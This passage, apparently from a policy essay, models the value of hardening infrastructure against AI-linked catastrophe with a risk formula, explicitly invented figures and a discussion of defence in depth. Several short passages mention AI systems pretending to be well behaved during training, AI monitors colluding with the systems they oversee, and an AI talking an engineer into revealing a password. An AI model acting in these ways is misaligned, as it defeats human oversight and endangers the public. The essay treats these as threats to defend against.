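Defenders can avoid part of the dilemma by investing in restoration. A utility that keeps spare transformers and trained staff can recover more quickly without gaining any power over its neighbours. The spares should stay close to where people need them, because a captured government could withhold a central stockpile, as Chinese officials withheld grain from starving villages during the Great Leap Forward.

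Dispersing control has to mean different things for different endpoints. A water supply is safer when it is split among many companies that can each operate alone, because the rest keep supplying water when one fails. But letting many generals each launch a missile alone is much more dangerous than letting one do so, because a single bad decision by any of them is enough to cause a launch. For weapons, dispersed control should mean that several independent people have to agree before anyone can act. Requiring agreement also makes a legitimate launch slower and easier to block, and governments that rely on a fast response to deter an attack have been reluctant to accept that.

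## Calculating what hardening an endpoint is worth

A minister deciding whether to pay for hardening needs an estimate of how much catastrophic risk it would remove. Security planners already make similar estimates for ordinary attacks. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) starts with scenarios in which attackers damage a single asset, assesses the consequences, the asset's weaknesses and the likelihood of an attack, and then compares the benefits of protection with its costs.

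Many risk-analysis methods use the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. If there is a 10% chance that someone attacks a substation this year, a 50% chance that the attack succeeds, and a successful attack would cost $20 million, the expected loss is $1 million. The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found this breakdown suitable for organising information. But it found none of the department's methods adequate for making decisions, except those for natural disasters, because nobody had tested their validity and reliability. Estimates for AI catastrophes are even harder to test, since none has happened. The formula is still useful for identifying which disagreements would change a decision.

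### Building the formula one term at a time

We can divide the total risk of a given outcome into 100 units. Each unit is 1% of that risk, whether the total is a 10% chance of catastrophe or a 0.1% chance. The first term, p, is the number of units that come from one route. For persuasion, p might be 25.

The second term, f, is the fraction of the route's risk that would disappear if nobody could use the endpoint to do harm and nobody found a replacement for it. If f is 0.7 for persuasion, hardening the endpoint can remove at most 17.5 of that route's 25 units of risk.

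The third term, e, is the fraction of those 17.5 units that hardening would block. It depends on who operates the endpoint:

e = (1 − u) × a + u × b

Here u is the share of authorised misuse, a is how effective hardening is against outsiders, and b is how effective it is against authorised users. If u is 0.6, a is 0.6 and b is 0.1, then e is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.3. Hardening would block 5.25 units.

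The last term, s, is the fraction of the blocked harm that returns through substitution. If s is 0.3, the units removed fall from 5.25 to about 3.7. Adding up the same calculation for every route gives the value of hardening:

**Risk removed = sum over routes of p × f × e × (1 − s)**

If the replacement attack does more harm than the original would have, s is greater than 1 and hardening increases the risk. This happened with metal detectors at airports, if we count incidents rather than harm.

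Each term has to be an average weighted by harm. Suppose a utility stops 90% of attacks by amateurs and 50% of attacks by experts, and amateurs carry out nine attacks in ten. It stops 86% of all attacks. But if amateurs would cause 10 units of harm and experts 30, it prevents only (0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 30) / 40, or 60%, of the harm. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, warned that multiplying such terms can misdirect money for protecting infrastructure. One reason is that the terms can be correlated, as they are here, where experts are both harder to stop and more damaging.

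### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Their order roughly follows the evidence that persuasion often needs a weapon or a grid to cause harm and displacement seldom does, but nobody has measured any of them. "The endpoint" means all the weapons, grids and payment systems that a government might harden together, because f would be much lower for any one of them. In a *direct attack*, an AI system or a hacker attacks the endpoint without help from persuasion, capture or displacement.

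In every row, a is 0.6, b is 0.1 and s is 0.3.

| Route | p | f | u | e | Units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | 40 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 16.8 |
| Persuasion | 25 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 3.7 |
| Institutional capture | 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.1 |
| Economic displacement | 15 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Total | 100 | | | | 22.3 |

Hardening removes about 22.3 of the 100 units of risk, and three quarters of that reduction comes from direct attack. Capture carries half as much risk as direct attack but contributes only about a sixteenth as much to the reduction, because half of its risk does not require the endpoint and nearly all of the rest comes from people authorized to operate it.

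The next table changes f and u for the three non-physical routes and leaves everything else alone.

| Assumption about the non-physical routes | Units removed |
|---|---|
| None of them needs the endpoint (f = 0) | 16.8 |
| Original numbers | 22.3 |
| All of them always need it (f = 1) | 27.8 |
| Original f, but outsiders do all the harm (u = 0) | 29.6 |
| All of them always need it, and outsiders do all the harm | 42.0 |

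The whole disagreement about whether non-physical routes end at a physical endpoint therefore accounts for 11 units, the difference between 16.8 and 27.8. If they all do, who operates the endpoint accounts for up to another 14. Starting from the original numbers, setting f to 1 adds less than 6 units, while setting u to 0 adds more than 7. With these numbers, who operates the endpoint matters modestly more than whether the route ends there.

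The operator matters because a is much higher than b. A defender cannot turn officials into outsiders, but raising b from 0.1 to 0.6 would have the same effect on the total. Even perfect hardening with no substitution would remove only 70.5 units, because the other 29.5 never pass through the endpoint.

### Dividing a budget

A defender deciding where to spend the next pound needs to know what a small improvement is worth. Raising a by 0.01 removes about 0.35 more units, and raising b by 0.01 removes about 0.15. Some measures, such as restoring a power grid quickly, work whoever caused the failure, and one that raises both a and b by 0.01 removes about 0.49. Reducing s by 0.01, for example by protecting the attacker's most likely alternative as well, removes about 0.32.

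Protection against outsiders is worth more here because direct attack accounts for so much of the risk. If direct attack fell below 11.5 units, or about 16% of the remaining risk, and the other routes stayed the same, improving b would be worth more than improving a. Two people who disagree about how likely a direct attack is may therefore divide the budget differently, even if they accept every other number.

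With the original numbers, a small improvement in a is the better purchase unless it costs more than about 2.4 times as much as the same improvement in b. It could easily cost more than that, because an owner who has already reached 0.6 against outsiders has probably used up the cheap measures, while one at 0.1 against authorised users may not have tried a two-person rule. If raising a by 0.01 costs $1 million and raising b by 0.01 costs $300,000, spending $1 million on a removes 0.35 units, and spending it on b removes 0.49.

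A single value of b also hides differences between routes. A second signature may stop an engineer deceived by a caller, but a minister who has captured the state can appoint both people who sign. An improvement in b that works only against persuasion is worth half as much, about 0.07 units for each 0.01.

More spending does not always raise a, either. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that adding guards at nuclear sites can increase the risk they are supposed to reduce. There are three possible reasons:

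- a new guard may be working for the attackers
- guards may leave the work to one another
- managers who feel safer may take more risks

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these, including the first.

Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the result depends on how fast each guard's performance is assumed to decline as more guards are added. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. If each extra guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current value, the force soon becomes almost 100% effective. Nobody had published data showing which assumption is closer to the truth.

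Bunn also pointed out that a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule. If three attackers face five guards and one guard is on their side, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20 makes little difference. In the formula, hiring more guards may raise u, because more people could abuse their access, and may also raise b, because the guards can watch each other.

He also objected to describing a guard force as effective without saying against whom. A force that reliably defeats three attackers may fail badly against ten. American nuclear sites therefore plan for a specified number and type of attackers, and test their defences against mock attackers with non-lethal weapons. Likewise, a value of 0.6 for *a* means little without a description of the attacker. An owner who measured it against today's criminal gangs would learn little about how the same defences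 would perform against a much more capable AI system.

### Why partial defences multiply

Hardening that removes 22 units out of 100 may look disappointing, but it is seldom the only defence. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from happening, *response* stops it from becoming global, and *resilience* keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing a long-term recovery. Extinction requires all three to fail:

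chance of extinction = chance that prevention fails × chance that response then fails × chance that resilience then fails

If the three chances are 20%, 50% and 10%, the chance of extinction is 1%. Halving any of them halves the result, but taking 10 percentage points off the first lowers it to 0.5%, while taking 10 points off the second lowers it only to 0.8%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which of the three chances defenders can halve the most times with the money they have. Three measures that each let half the danger through would together let through an eighth.

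In the worked example, hardening leaves 77.7 units of risk, and a response programme that halved whatever remained would reduce this to about 38.9. With that programme in place, hardening still removes 22.3% of the risk, but this amounts to only about 11 units. A country that already recovers well from disasters should therefore be willing to pay less for hardening than one that doesn't.

Some layers are not worth strengthening. A large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so money spent on response would achieve little. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend it on deflecting asteroids and securing food instead. Response is similarly weak against a nuclear launch, but it can shorten a blackout.

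When every layer has a reasonable chance of working, a large budget should usually fund all three, because the cheapest improvements in any one layer eventually run out. A small budget may run out before those improvements do, in which case it can be best to spend it all on one layer.

Multiplying the chances is valid only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier layers have failed. Emergency planners may contain half of all incidents in normal conditions but far fewer when the telephones are down. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of storing the plan for a power cut on a computer. They also acknowledge that their analysis leaves out interactions between layers. For instance, travel restrictions during a pandemic may slow its spread but also delay research into a treatment.

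Better prevention can make the response to catastrophes look worse. Sienicki and Sienicki note that if a measure mainly prevents recoverable catastrophes, the remaining ones are harder to recover from on average. Suppose hardening reduces the chance of a recoverable catastrophe from 8% to 4% and the chance of a permanent one from 2% to 1.5%. The share of catastrophes that end in recovery falls from 80% to about 73%, although both kinds have become less likely. The chance of permanent loss is therefore the better measure of whether hardening helped.

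### When defences fail together

Several defences can also fail for the same reason. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, it is 10%, the same as with a single technique.

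Dung and Mai checked seven methods of aligning AI systems with people's intentions against seven conditions that could make those methods fail. Three of the methods are cheap and easy to add to current training: having people rate the system's answers, having another AI system rate them, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger system. These three share nearly all their weaknesses. For example, all three could fail if a system learned early in training to pretend to be well behaved. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it covers only some of the methods and conditions.

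A less reliable defence can be worth more than a better one if it fails in different circumstances. Suppose a utility has an alarm that misses 10% of intrusions. If it adds a second alarm that misses only 5%, but the first alarm misses all of those too, 5% of intrusions still go undetected. If it instead adds one that misses 30%, for reasons unrelated to the first alarm's failures, only 3% go undetected.

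Physical systems have the same problem. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, whose backup hydraulic lines failed together. The value of e in the worked example already reflects an assumed overall performance, so an owner who calculates e by multiplying the failure rates of several locks and alarms may set it much too high.

AI could create new connections of this kind, for example if many utilities rely on the same model. Dung and Mai also discuss the possibility of AI monitors colluding with the AI systems they oversee. Mechanical limits and human checks may be slower or less accurate than an AI monitor, but they are unlikely to share its flaws.

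### Harm the formula leaves out

The formula adds up the routes as if each did its damage alone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would by itself. In their smaller example from aviation, a terrorist attack at one airport diverted aircraft to another, which became so congested that pilots could not use the taxiway. Two aircraft then collided on the runway, in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Someone estimating the risks of terrorism and runway collisions separately would have missed this connection.

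Persuasion and displacement may do much of their harm this way, by weakening response capacity and starting a disempowerment spiral. In the formula, this would lower effectiveness in every row. If years of disinformation and lost tax revenue reduced a from 0.6 to 0.5, hardening would remove about 3.5 fewer units, almost as many as it originally removes from the persuasion route. Displacement may therefore matter to how well the endpoint is protected even though its f is low.

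The result also depends on which outcome the 100 units describe. If they describe the risk of mass death, the calculation leaves out a permanent loss of human influence in which nobody dies. Adding 50 units for that outcome, with f at 0, would leave the amount removed at 22.3 but reduce its share of the total from 22% to about 15%. Counting one unit of each outcome equally is also a value judgement.

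### Common errors

Analysts can easily count one route twice. When an AI system talks an engineer into revealing her password and then uses it to shut down a grid, the case fits under both persuasion and direct attack. If analysts put 10 units of such cases in both rows, they credit hardening with removing 4.2 units in one row and about 1.5 in the other, although the catastrophes are the same. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that pathways to catastrophe are neither mutually exclusive nor independent. A simple solution is to place each chain in the row where it begins and use u to record who operates the endpoint.

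Treating a replaceable trigger as essential makes hardening look more valuable than it is. If a scenario ends with a blackout that causes a fragile society to collapse, an analyst may assume the grid is essential and set f to 1 and s to 0. For a route of 20 units with a at 0.6 and no authorised misuse, hardening would then remove 12 units. If attackers could cause the same collapse by other means and s was really 0.9, it would remove only 1.2. Analysts can also undervalue hardening by counting replaceability twice, lowering f because other triggers exist and then raising s for the same reason.

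Hardening may be worth its cost even when f is low. In the worked example, it removes 16.8 units through direct attack alone, even if no non-physical route needs the endpoint. The low f is then a reason to pay for other measures too, such as protecting incomes or limiting what officials can order. The value of f matters much more when direct attack is rare. If direct attack accounted for only 5 units and the other routes stayed the same, hardening would remove about 7.6 units with the original values of f, but only 2.1 if f were 0 for all three non-physical routes.
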